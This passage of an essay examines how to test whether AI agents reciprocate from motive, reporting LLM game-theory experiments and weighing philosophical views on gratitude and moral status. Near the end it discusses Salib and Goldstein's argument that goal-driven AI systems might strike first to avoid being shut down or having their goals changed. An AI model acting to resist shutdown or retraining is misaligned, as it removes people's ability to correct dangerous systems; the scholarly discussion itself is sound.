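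The wholesaler now announces that it will close for good on Friday, and makes a final early delivery. The scripted program pays early as usual. The self-interested program waits until the bill is due, since it has nothing more to gain from the wholesaler. The motivated program pays early if the cost is small enough. Varying the cost helps to distinguish the motivated program from the scripted one, which pays early however much it costs.

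This test works only if the program knows that the dealings are about to end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* did not account for this, and a later version corrected it. The last round must also be private. If other suppliers can see the payment, a self-interested program may pay early for the sake of its reputation.

The final delivery could also have come early because a driver misread the date or a court ordered it. In Rabin's model, a player with no alternative shows a kindness of 0. If Ben can only cooperate, Ann gets 3X by cooperating and 5X by defecting, so she defects, however small the stakes. Rabin explains that "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must". He adds that experiments support a role for motives, but a less extreme one than his model implies, so a motivated reciprocator might still return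 a little.

In the middle of a long relationship, a self-interested program would also respond differently to accidental and deliberate early deliveries, since a driver's mistake is little evidence of how the wholesaler will behave next month. The test therefore works best when the relationship has a known end. A scripted program then pays early after both kinds of delivery, a self-interested program after neither, and a motivated program mainly after the deliberate one. A failed attempt to help is the reverse of an accidental delivery. If the wholesaler sends the goods early but the lorry breaks down, the wholesaler has shown good will but the program has no benefit to return.

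A tester can also offer a new way to repay. For example, the wholesaler might lose its customer records just before it closes down, when the ordering program has a copy of some of them. A rule about early payment doesn't cover this, and a self-interested program has nothing to gain by helping a business that is closing. A program that intends to reciprocate would help if it recognised that sharing the records would repay the favour and had permission to share them. If it didn't have permission, its failure to help would show only that it lacked the capacity. The tester also has to give the program the same chance to help a wholesaler that never did the shop a favour, to check whether it helps everyone.

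| Situation | Scripted reciprocator | Self-interested reciprocator | Motivated reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate help, many rounds to come | Returns it | Returns it if this pays later | Returns it |
| Deliberate help, known and private last round | Returns it | Does not return it | Returns it if the cost is small enough |
| Accidental or compelled help, last round | Returns it | Does not return it | Returns little or nothing |
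| Failed attempt to help, last round | Does nothing | Does nothing | May still give something |
| New way to repay, no later dealings | Does nothing unless its rule covers the case | Does nothing | Repays if it sees the chance and is able to |

A programmer who had read the table could write a rule for every row, so the tests are most informative on cases that the agent's makers didn't anticipate. Such cases are hard to find for language models because their training text includes many stories about favours and much of the literature on these games.

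### Language models when the end is near

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, informed the models of the chance of ending and instructed them to maximise their total score. Models now a few generations old played in tournaments with ten classic strategies, and successful players multiplied from one phase to the next. The two more advanced models cooperated at these rates:

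| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the third condition, the chance of another round was 25%, well below the 2/3 at which cooperating with a tit-for-tat player becomes worthwhile. Gemini's cooperation fell sharply, as a self-interested reciprocator's would. The number of Gemini players rose from 2 of the 24 to 16, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of the five phases.

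Most of GPT-4o mini's frequent cooperation must have been generosity or habit, because about three-quarters of all moves were opening moves, when the partner had not yet done anything to reciprocate. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a game lasts 1.33 rounds on average. The researchers also ran each condition only once, and the mix of opponents changed as the tournaments went on.

Affonso's ten-round games had a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, but fell to 0% in round ten, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is what Duffy and Muñoz-García's pretender does, and it is strong evidence that nothing like intrinsic reciprocity governed those models' final moves. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, while Affonso puts the human rate at 10 to 20%. He suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for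 the Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that Claude Opus 4.6 may not have changed its behaviour in the last round. It nearly always copied its partner's previous move. At its usual rates, it would have cooperated in about 57% of last rounds if 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the round before. The 59% is plausible because its opponents were fixed strategies, some of which always defected. Continuing to reciprocate in the last round would count against self-interest, but a scripted reciprocator would do the same. Affonso didn't vary whether the partner's help was deliberate, which is the comparison that could distinguish a scripted response from a motive to reciprocate.

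A model may also keep cooperating because it hasn't worked out what the end of the game implies. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the prompt stated a chance of continuing than when it gave a fixed end. But with a fixed end, the model's cooperation didn't drop in the last round, as people's partly does. The paper concludes that the model had retrieved a general association between the type of game and a way of playing, without reasoning back from the last round. Smaller models played the same way with both prompts.

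Other agents gave up cooperation gradually. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose an amount, and their combined payoff was highest when both chose 3.75. After the experimenters simulated a betrayal in round six, one agent retaliated, then returned to 3.75 when its opponent made amends. The paper explains this with terms for trust and dislike of inequality. Yet the agent moved to 4.5 in round nine and in the last round chose 5.25, the amount that maximised its own payoff. An estimate of its concern for fairness based on the middle of the game would have been much too high.

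*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied games in which players help others who can't repay them directly. When the games had a fixed end and no gossip, every model defected consistently except GPT-4o Mini, which had a cooperation rate of 23%. When the games had no fixed end and players' conduct was the subject of public gossip, every model cooperated to some degree. Because both features changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, but both changes give a self-interested agent more reason to help.

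### The reasons that models give

Payne and Alloui-Cros asked the models to write a short rationale before every move and collected nearly 32,000 of them. They argue that these rationales are part of how the models decide, rather than justifications added afterwards. A language model produces its output in order, so a rationale written before a move can influence it.

In their best example, Gemini made a mistake. The game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, but Gemini calculated that it would last four rounds on average instead of 1.33, and it cooperated. The sample of rationales they analysed included 146 moves in that condition where Gemini mentioned how long the game might last, and this was the only one where it cooperated. The error plausibly caused the move. But this is a single case, and the rationale was about earning more points later, so it would be evidence of an instrumental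 motive.

Their other evidence is weaker. They point to correlations between what rationales mention and what models do, but with a 10% chance of the game ending, Gemini cooperated 87.2% of the time when its rationale mentioned the game's length and 85.3% when it didn't. Some rationales also fail to support the move. GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as almost a non-sequitur. Two other language models classified the rationales, using different criteria for what counts as thinking about an opponent. One counted only rationales with a theory of the opponent's strategy, while the other counted any mention of past moves.

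Even a rationale that influences a move is weak evidence of motive. Language models learn from text in which people explain cooperation by fairness, trust and gratitude, so they can give such explanations whatever led to the move. These models also had instructions to maximise their score, so a rationale about points may partly repeat the instructions, and the absence of gratitude from it is only weak evidence that gratitude played no part.

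Affonso's word counts show that a model's vocabulary can be misleading evidence of its intentions. The Gemini 3 models often wrote about "trust" and "reputation" through round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. A reader who saw only the first nine rationales might have taken the talk of trust for good will. The Claude models referred to fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other providers' models, but a scripted reciprocator trained on similar text could do that too.

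Researchers would learn more by editing a model's rationale than by reading it. They could change "the partner chose to help" to "the partner had no choice", let the model continue, and see whether its move changed. If it did, the move would depend at least partly on the rationale. Researchers would still need the tests with a last round to find out whether the model was responding to good will or to the prospect of more help.

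### Whose intention it is when a provider can change it

Peter Railton suggests that AI systems may need something like the motives behind human cooperation, which implies that providers should try to build such motives in. Rewarding a model for cooperating in ordinary repeated games wouldn't be enough, because all three kinds of reciprocator can do well in them. The training would have to reward behaviour that distinguishes them, such as returning deliberate help but not accidental help in a last round. The model might then learn only the right responses to those cases, and the trainers would lose some of their best tests.

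If the training did succeed, the intention could still be the agent's own rather than the provider's. Much of people's gratitude comes from their upbringing, and nobody concludes that it belongs to their parents. The provider may want its product to treat helpful partners well, but it probably never heard about Tuesday's early delivery and so can't have been motivated by it.

The provider's continuing control is a more serious difficulty. Earp and colleagues call relationships between people and AI systems "layered" because a third party, the provider, shapes how the other two interact. When Replika's companions stopped returning sexual advances, the cause was the provider's update, regardless of what any individual user had done. If a human lover suddenly did the same, one would look for the cause in the lover or in something that had happened between the two.

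A provider can make such a change by blocking certain outputs without altering the underlying model. Any disposition to reciprocate would then remain, just as a nurse can stay fond of a patient after being ordered to stop visiting. The provider can also retrain or replace the model, which may remove the disposition itself. A user who gets a refusal can't tell which of these has happened.

An intention that someone else could remove may still be real while it lasts. A drug or an injury could end a person's gratitude, but the gratitude is still theirs today. However, people's gratitude isn't normally adjusted by others for commercial reasons, as an agent's responses to kindness could be by its provider. If a provider keeps changing those responses, its policy will predict the agent's behaviour better than the partner's kindness does, and there is little reason to credit the agent with an intention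 of its own.

Many people who form attachments to chatbots know about this control. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found companies' changes, such as new restrictions and withdrawn models, more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. The study separates a companion's *agency*, its perceived capacity to act intentionally, from its *autonomy*, the freedom that the platform allows it. Someone who draws this distinction can believe, after an update, that the companion is still willing to reciprocate but the platform is preventing it. This could conceivably be true if the company has only restricted the model, but it would be false if the company has replaced it.

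Users have some control too. Lee and colleagues describe people who write instructions for how a companion should behave, or who move it to another company's platform after an unwelcome update. If a user has told her companion to be affectionate whenever she confides in it, its affection is at least partly obedience. If she moves it by copying its instructions and old conversations into a different model, any affection it then returns must come from that text or from the new model, because nothing else was transferred.

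## Whether the motive behind a returned favour matters morally

Suppose a wholesaler has dealt for years with two shops. Whenever she delivered early, both shops' ordering programs paid her early, so she received the same money on the same days from each. She then learns that one program was following a rule while the other was responding to her good will. She may wonder whether she owes the second program anything she doesn't owe the first.

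She may also wonder whether either program has *moral status*, meaning that it matters for its own sake and that people can wrong it. That is a separate question, since customers can wrong a shopkeeper even if they owe him no gratitude for what he sells them.

### What gratitude responds to

In *On Benefits*, the Roman philosopher Seneca distinguished the thing given from the benefit, which he located in the giver's goodwill. If a man ransoms his friend from pirates and another pirate then captures the friend, the friend has lost his freedom again but still has reason to be grateful for the man's kindness. John Basore's translation, *Seneca's Essays Volume III*, places the benefit in the giver's "intention", which here means wishing the receiver well. On this view, someone who gets help from an unwitting giver owes that giver no gratitude.

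Seneca thought a gift could be a benefit even if the giver gained from it too, and that it was spiteful to deny this. But the giver must have had the receiver in mind. Seneca said he owed only the price to a merchant whose corn kept him alive, because the merchant was thinking only of profit.

To show how a mixed motive affects the debt, he imagined a man who can win public office by ransoming ten captives. If the man picks a captive out of a large number, the captive owes him for that choice. If there are only ten captives, they owe him nothing, because he needed all of them. If he draws lots, a captive owes him very little, for the chance of being drawn.

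By this standard, the wholesaler owes no gratitude to a program that pays her early only to secure next month's favours, since the program is in the merchant's position. She might owe a little to a program with mixed motives if it had chosen her over equally useful suppliers.

Seneca also tells a story about Plato, who crossed a river without being asked for a fare and felt he owed the ferryman a favour. He changed his mind when he saw the ferryman carry everyone else across for free. Much of the help chatbots give is like the ferryman's, because they make the same effort for every user.

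A program that follows a rule is more like someone who helps under compulsion. Seneca held that the receiver of such help is indebted to whoever compelled it. The wholesaler would then be indebted to the person who wrote the program's rule or chose to use it. But that person may never have heard of her, and if so, she owes them no more than any other supplier does.

One of Seneca's imagined opponents objects that the sun and moon do people no kindness because they can't stop moving. Seneca, who regarded them as divine, replies that being compelled by an outside force differs from being unable to wish otherwise. A good man can't leave a kind act undone and remain good, but his kindness is still real. In Rabin's model, a player with no alternative shows no kindness. Seneca would accept this for a player whom someone else compels, but not for one whose own character rules out the alternative.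 So always returning help doesn't by itself disqualify a well-trained model from gratitude.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar claim about resentment in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Pamela Hieronymi's book on the essay, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, quotes his example of a person who treads on someone's hand. The injury may hurt as much whether the person acted by accident or out of contempt, but the victim will generally feel a kind of resentment at the contempt that he wouldn't feel at an accident. Strawson used the term *reactive attitudes* for resentment, gratitude and other responses to the good or ill will that people show in their behaviour.

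Some excuses leave the agent fully responsible in general but show that this act expressed no ill will. Others show that the agent was not responsible, either temporarily or because of who they are, as with a young child. Strawson thought an *objective attitude* appropriate towards people who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, according to The Open University's teaching material on him. This attitude excludes some of the reactive attitudes. Someone who takes it tries to manage or treat the agent and doesn't take offence. That seems the right attitude to a rule-following program that stops paying early. The wholesaler can have the program repaired, and can resent the shop's owner if he changed the rule to spite her.

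Both philosophers argue from the premise that gratitude and resentment respond to someone's will, and so are out of place where there is none. The premise fits how people revise these feelings. A woman who learns that a stranger paid her bill by mistake may still be glad of the money, but she will usually stop feeling grateful to him. The premise leaves open what an artificial agent would need in order to have a will. A program without consciousness could deserve gratitude if a stable disposition and some inner state that explains it are enough, but not if goodwill has to be felt.

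Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from Strawson's essay but doubts that praise and blame track anything as deep as motives. Gogoshin argues that people can't observe each other's minds, and that their responses directly shape behaviour because approval is pleasant and disapproval hurts. Praise and blame therefore require only that an agent can reliably follow moral rules. A robot that could do this would be responsible enough to belong to the moral community, although Gogoshin doesn't claim that this would give it the rights that others may have because they are sentient.

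People have to judge motives by behaviour, but they can still care about the motives themselves. The person whose hand was trodden on infers contempt from how the other person walked on, but stops resenting it on learning that the other person was blind. The resentment depended on the ill will that the behaviour seemed to show. Gogoshin's argument is stronger for obligations than for gratitude. In one of the paper's examples, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a bar to watch the end of a match. Breaking the promise is wrong even if the friend never learns the reason or resents it. Similarly, the wholesaler must deliver what both shops have bought, regardless of why their programs paid her early.

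### Van Wynsberghe's objection to reciprocal robots

If gratitude is a response to goodwill, a robot that only simulates goodwill could make people feel indebted when they owe it nothing. Partly for this reason, the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe argued in 2022 that roboticists should stop designing social robots for reciprocity with users.

Some roboticists have proposed reciprocity as a benchmark for successful interaction with robots. The benchmark concerns what people perceive, so a robot can meet it by only seeming able to reciprocate. Van Wynsberghe cites a study in which older adults and a care robot called Hobbit helped each other, and the participants came to believe the support was mutual. She also cites reports that owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners want to do something nice for them, although a Roomba doesn't know it has owners. In her view, people mistake such a machine's obedience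 for a favour, so designing robots to seem reciprocal means designing them to deceive people.

She considers the reply that people also play roles with one another, and that a user satisfied with a robot has no grounds for complaint. She answers that deception between people doesn't justify building it into machines. Other researchers hope that robots could teach children to cooperate, but she doubts that the lesson would carry over to people. Unlike a robot, which obeys and needs charging and software updates, another child may refuse to play and has quite different needs.

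Her other argument comes from *care ethics*, a tradition that starts from relationships in which people depend on each other. The political theorist Joan Tronto, one of its main figures, extended reciprocity beyond the pair who give and receive care, arguing that society also owes something to carers as a group and should at least ensure that caring doesn't leave them poorer. Van Wynsberghe fears that robots will take money, training and attention away from carers. Hospital staff who felt that a delivery robot deserved a break might end up doing its work as well as their own. She would rather engineers built machines that help carers, such as powered frames that nurses wear to lift patients.

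The charge of deception depends on users holding a false belief, and not all of her examples show that they do. Hobbit's users apparently believed the support was mutual. Roomba owners may feel like giving the machine a rest without believing it did them a favour, much as people pat a car that has got them up a hill. People in the survey by von Schenk and colleagues tended to disagree that machines need or desire money. But a feeling of debt could influence someone who knows it is misplaced, and a company could exploit that without deceiving anyone.

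The argument about carers would hold even if every user understood what the robot was. It depends on the empirical premise that people give to robots what they would otherwise have given to human carers. Van Wynsberghe supports this premise with plausible examples but no measurements. A care home that buys a robot instead of hiring a nurse fits the premise, but an owner who spends ten minutes fussing over a robot vacuum cleaner might otherwise have spent that time watching television.

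### Dale's reply from evolution

Dale (2025), in *Robots, Wrasse, and the Evolution of Reciprocity*, defends reciprocity as a design feature against van Wynsberghe. He argues that reciprocity evolved to foster cooperation in human groups, and that the robotics literature has mostly ignored this reason for its existence. He adds that designers should consider indirect reciprocity as well as direct reciprocity, in which the receiver repays the giver.

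The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, called its clients, but it often prefers the mucus that protects their skin. A client that gets bitten may chase the cleaner or go elsewhere, which gives the cleaner a reason to treat that client well. Other fish also watch, and are more likely to approach a cleaner they have seen treat a client well, so good service to one client can bring in others, as with indirect reciprocity among people.

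Biologists can explain reciprocity in fish without attributing gratitude to them. *The reciprocity controversy* (Carter, 2014) defines reciprocity as cooperative investment that depends on the cooperation received in return. A robot scripted to return help meets that definition. If the purpose of reciprocity is to sustain cooperation, the robot serves that purpose, and a person who cooperates with it in response is not making a mistake. On this view, van Wynsberghe is wrong to regard a robot's reciprocity as fake just because the robot lacks a human-like motive.

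Indirect reciprocity also suggests uses for robots that her focus on human-robot pairs leaves out. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025) studies it as a way to support cooperation between children and robots, and raises the question of how a robot should balance individual participation in family activities. For example, a robot might give the next turn in a game to a child who just helped her brother. The robot would then be rewarding help between people without asking for anything itself.

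The reply depends on the doubtful premise that what reciprocity evolved to do determines what is valuable about it. The taste for sweetness presumably evolved because it led animals to energy-rich food, but an artificial sweetener isn't nourishing just because it sets off the same response. People may value a friend's returned kindness because it shows that the friend cares about them, whatever led their ancestors to value it.

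The cleaner fish also provide an argument against Dale. In *Indirect reciprocity in asymmetric interactions*, Johnstone and Bshary modelled a game loosely based on them, in which one side can help or exploit whoever approaches. They found that apparent altruism can make exploitation more profitable, because a cleaner that is seen to help attracts clients it can then bite. A companion app could work similarly if its warmth drew in lonely users and its provider then sold their data. A robot's reciprocity may therefore sustain an exchange that is not good for the person in it.

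Part of the disagreement is about what "reciprocity" means. Carter thinks the controversy over reciprocity in biology depends more on semantics than on disputes about observable behaviour, and the same may be true here. A robot can reciprocate by the biologists' definition, but by Seneca's standard it can't confer a benefit without goodwill. A designer deceives users only by leading them to believe in goodwill that isn't there. Dale's account doesn't remove that kind of deception, and an evolutionary account of cooperation can't show whether money spent on robots would have gone to nurses.

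### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher answers the charge of deception more directly. Under his *ethical behaviourism*, a robot can have significant moral status if it is "roughly performatively equivalent" to other beings that have it, meaning that it behaves in roughly the same way.

The argument is about evidence for moral status, which may really depend on a being's capacity to suffer or some other mental state. People can know of such states in others only through behaviour, and they accept that evidence as good enough for each other and for animals, so to be consistent they must also accept equally good behavioural evidence from a robot. The argument is compatible with robots and people having inner lives, and doesn't depend on a mind being nothing more than behaviour.

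In van Wynsberghe's case, ethical behaviourism implies that a robot that always acted like a grateful person would not be deceiving its users in any way they could object to, since they have no better grounds for believing that their friends are grateful. Ethical behaviourists can still condemn other kinds of deception. For example, a companion robot that secretly recorded its owner's conversations would be hiding a capacity that its behaviour gave her no reason to suspect.

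Few current robots would pass such a test for gratitude. A hundred early payments fall far short of the varied behaviour of a grateful person. A behaviourist can treat two programs with the same record differently if they behave differently in a private last round. Ethical behaviourism differs from Seneca's view only when two agents would act identically in every possible situation but one lacks goodwill.

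The weak point is the assumption that equivalent behaviour is equally good evidence in both cases. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the theory is strongest if it relies on *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting whatever hypothesis best accounts for the evidence. But facts other than behaviour can change which explanation is best. When a friend expresses gratitude, the observer knows that she has a similar brain and history to his, so a feeling like his own is a good explanation. When a language model expresses gratitude, its training on text by grateful people could also explain the words, which is a reason to trust them less.

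A defender could correctly reply that people also learn from others how to express gratitude, and that the way a behaviour was acquired doesn't show that the feeling is absent. But the objection depends only on the weaker claim that the same behaviour can be worse evidence of a feeling in one case than in another.

The philosopher Henry Shevlin proposed testing instead whether a robot is *cognitively* equivalent to humans or animals that already have moral status. Danaher stands by the behavioural test in his reply, *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021). Testing for cognitive equivalence would allow researchers to use what they know about a system's internal processes, but they would first have to decide which processes matter. For humans, they have worked that out largely by relating brain activity to behaviour and to what people report.

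Gogoshin accepts that people judge one another on limited and fallible evidence but disagrees with Danaher's conclusion about how they should treat robots. People may spend resources on agents that can't reciprocate, and a malicious designer could lure kind people into danger with a machine that imitates pain. These risks are real, but they have to be weighed against the risk of neglecting a being that does suffer. They are reasons for caution in acting on behavioural evidence but don't show that the evidence is bad.

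### Two contract theories

Moral standing, like gratitude, might depend on reciprocity. In *contract theories*, the rules of morality or justice are those that suitably placed people would agree to, and a being's standing may depend on whether it can be a party to the agreement. In some versions, the criterion is whether it can return cooperation, and in others it is whether it is disposed to.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. He compared two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* always makes the choice that will benefit it most. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate too, even when it could gain by cheating them, as long as cooperation leaves it better off than if nobody cooperated. Gauthier argued that self-interested people would choose to become constrained maximisers because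 people are "translucent", meaning that others can partly see which kind they are.

How well they must see can be worked out for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it gets exploited with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect. The average payoffs are:

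- Constrained maximiser: *r*(1 + 2*p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- Straightforward maximiser: *r*(1 + 4*q*) + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*rq*

The constrained maximiser does better if *p*/*q* > (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*). This means *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q* if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than 6.5 times *q* if only one in ten are. If constrained maximisers can't tell the two kinds apart at all, *p* equals *q* and the straightforward maximiser always does better.

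Gauthier's argument therefore depends on translucency. On this argument, the disposition to cooperate matters as well as the ability, because partners look for someone who won't cheat when cheating pays. A constrained maximiser would cooperate in a known last round, where a self-interested reciprocator would defect. But it need not feel gratitude or respond to its partner's kindness. It cooperates because its partner is also disposed to cooperate, and it adopted this disposition for its own benefit.

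John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave self-interest a much smaller role. He held that equal justice is owed to anyone with the capacity for a conception of their own good and for a *sense of justice*, a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. A minimum of this capacity is sufficient, so people who have more of it don't have stronger claims. Rawls left open whether the capacity is also necessary.

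Rawls's capacity is a capacity to acquire a motive, not the ability to detect, remember and repay a benefit. He thought that children come to love their parents because the parents evidently love them, and that a sense of justice grows out of this tendency to reciprocate. A completely paralysed man might therefore have a full sense of justice even if he could not repay anyone. A program scripted to repay every favour might have no sense of justice, and it is excluded by Rawls's premise that justice is owed to those who could come to act from principles of justice, not to everything that behaves in accordance with them.

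### Infants and people with severe disabilities

Infants can neither return cooperation nor intend to, and some people with profound lifelong cognitive disabilities may never be able to do either. Almost everyone believes that both groups have moral status, so anyone who makes reciprocity a condition of moral status has to explain how these groups have it.

Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't extend to people with severe congenital disabilities. Someone could try to include them indirectly by arguing that parents who are parties to the agreement would insist on protection for their children, and that healthy adults would want insurance against becoming disabled. But the first argument covers a child only as long as some contributor cares about her, and the second doesn't cover someone whose disability began before birth, since no adult who is bargaining now runs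 that risk. Neither argument makes the child's own interests the reason for protecting her.

Infants pose less of a problem for Rawls, because he counted an undeveloped capacity for a sense of justice as well as a developed one. He admitted that people who permanently lack the capacity "may present a difficulty" and didn't try to resolve it. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argued that postponing their case is itself unjust. A theory that starts from cooperation between roughly equal contributors settles its basic principles before it considers anyone else, although people with severe impairments have to live under those principles too.

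Basing moral standing on an undeveloped capacity also raises a problem about machines. If an infant has standing because she could develop a sense of justice, an untrained neural network might seem to have standing too, since someone might one day train it to have that sense. Hardly anyone would accept this. One answer is that the infant is already a living individual who will develop with ordinary care, whereas engineers would have to give the network its whole character. But upbringing also shapes much of a child's character, so the difference may be one of degree. A simpler explanation, which does not involve reciprocity, is that the infant matters now because she can suffer.

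In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) base a Kantian version of the requirement on Christine Korsgaard's work. In her example, one person can hold another to French law only if it applies to them both. Similarly, a business owner who demands a fair hearing from a bank must accept that she would owe the banker the same if their roles were reversed. Brand and Nannini conclude that an AI system can't share moral duties with people because it can't exchange roles with them. It doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as people do, and it lacks their vulnerability and fear of death.

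Brand and Nannini agree that this account of duties doesn't work for children or animals, but say that the exception doesn't extend to AI, which takes over the work of rational adults such as bank employees. That may justify keeping a program from having the final say on a loan, but it is a poor reason to deny standing to every artificial agent. A companion robot may have no authority over anyone, and if children are exempt because they can't take part in making the rules, the robot could be exempt for the same reason. The argument depends on the premise that parties to a duty must have the same basic constitution, and Brand and Nannini give "being a human being" as the relevant quality. Anyone who thinks that a non-human could be a moral agent will reject that premise.

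Care ethics includes a form of reciprocity that doesn't require the infant to repay anyone. The philosopher Eva Kittay, who drew on her experience of raising a severely disabled daughter, argued that society should in turn support the people who care for dependents. Everyone received care as an infant that they could not repay at the time. Kittay's account explains what is owed to carers better than it explains why the child herself matters, which requires the further premise that the child's needs have a claim on others.

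The cases of infants and people with severe disabilities are strong evidence that moral status requires neither the capacity nor the disposition to reciprocate. Either could still be sufficient for moral status, or could support some narrower standing, such as the right to take part in agreements. An artificial agent with no intention to reciprocate could therefore have moral status for another reason, such as the capacity to suffer.

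### Danielson's programmed agents

Gauthier's argument depends on people being translucent, but a program can be completely transparent if others can read its code. The philosopher Peter Danielson used this in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote simple agents as computer programs and let them respond to each other's principles of choice in games like the prisoner's dilemma, to test whether moral agents could do better than amoral ones, judged by self-interest alone.

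One of his agents, the *conditional cooperator*, is a version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser. It cooperates with any player that will cooperate with it. A *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only if the other player's cooperation depends on its own. It therefore defects against an *unconditional cooperator*, which cooperates whatever the other player does. The next table shows what each agent earns in a single round when both sides can read each other perfectly, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The straightforward maximiser in the table always defects.

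| Agent | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a straightforward maximiser | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as every other agent against every opponent. In a population with equal numbers of all four, it averages 3 points, compared with 2.5 for the conditional cooperator, 2 for the straightforward maximiser and 1.5 for the unconditional cooperator. Danielson concluded that Gauthier's agent was not the most rational choice, because it gave up gains it could have taken from players who would cooperate anyway.

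The result supports Gauthier's broader claim that an agent can benefit from constraining itself. It also shows that a disposition can be advantageous while being far from goodwill. The reciprocal cooperator exploits exactly those who are kind unconditionally, which most people would consider a vice. An assistant that helped every user regardless of how they behaved would be one of its victims. Danielson could point out that tolerating unconditional cooperators harms everyone else, because they also help straightforward maximisers survive. But someone who has been kind to an agent would hardly accept this harm as a reason for the agent to cheat them.

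His argument depends on each agent being able to tell what the other would do, which isn't easy even when they can read each other's code. If two programs simulate each other to find out whether the other will cooperate, each simulation may have to run another inside it, and so on forever. The programs can avoid this by cooperating only with exact copies of themselves, but then they miss the chance to cooperate with different programs that would also cooperate. Language models present a different difficulty, because their developers have access to every number in them but can't tell from those numbers how they will treat a partner.

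A programmed agent can be disposed to reciprocate because of its code alone, without feeling or goodwill. This disposition is enough for the kind of standing Gauthier had in mind, because others gain by dealing with such an agent and can rely on it. It isn't enough for Rawls unless the agent could also come to act from a sense of justice. It also doesn't give anyone a reason to care how the agent's life goes, if it has a life.

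### Salib and Goldstein's case for legal rights

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply the idea of mutual advantage to law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider future AI systems that pursue their own goals, which may conflict with people's. People would have a reason to shut such systems down or change their goals, and the systems would have a reason to act first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, each might do better by attacking, regardless of what the other did.

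Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by giving AI systems the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A system with these rights could sell its work and use the earnings to pursue its goals, and courts could make people keep their promises to it. Many small trades would then give each side a stream of future gains that it would lose by attacking. A right not to be mistreated wouldn't have this effect by itself, because it creates nothing to trade.

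Salib and Goldstein's argument requires AI systems to have goals, understand incentives and be able to keep agreements, but not to be conscious or have welfare needs. These requirements are close to a capacity for reciprocity, and a self-interested reciprocator would meet all of them. The case of infants doesn't refute the argument, because it offers one reason to grant certain legal rights, and someone can accept that reason while believing that infants have rights on different grounds.

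The most important premise is that each side expects more from trade than from attacking. Suppose trade brings an AI system 1 unit a year, starting now, and has a 95% chance of continuing each year. The expected total is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 units. If the system expected more than 20 units from seizing what it wanted, rights to trade would not be enough to deter it. Its expected gain from attacking would rise as it became more powerful.

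Salib and Goldstein answer part of this worry with the economic principle of *comparative advantage*. An AI system that did everything better than people would still have limited time and computing power, so it could gain by leaving people the work at which its lead was smallest. If it could do accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but make repairs only twice as fast, it would do better to do the accounts and pay a person to make the repairs. This shows that some trade can benefit both sides, but not that the benefit will exceed what the stronger side could take by force, or that people's share will be enough to live on.

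A right to own property also does little for a system if its provider can retrain it tomorrow to want something else, and a trading partner can't rely on the system's promises. For the rights to deter conflict, the law might also have to limit what providers may do to the systems they run. That would make the proposal much worse for people, who may need to retrain a system because its goals turn out to be dangerous.

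Motives matter again when trade stops paying, since a motivated reciprocator might still keep the peace and a self-interested one would not.

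## How people treat human and machine partners in experiments

People who play games for money care about their partner's motives. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which either a person or a random device can produce the same outcome. Players respond differently to the two, which they would not do if they cared only about what they received.

### When chance makes the choice

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, used a $10 ultimatum game, in which a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. Receivers stated in advance the smallest offer they would accept. Those who expected the other player to choose the offer demanded about $2.90 on average, while those who expected a random draw to set it demanded about $1.20.

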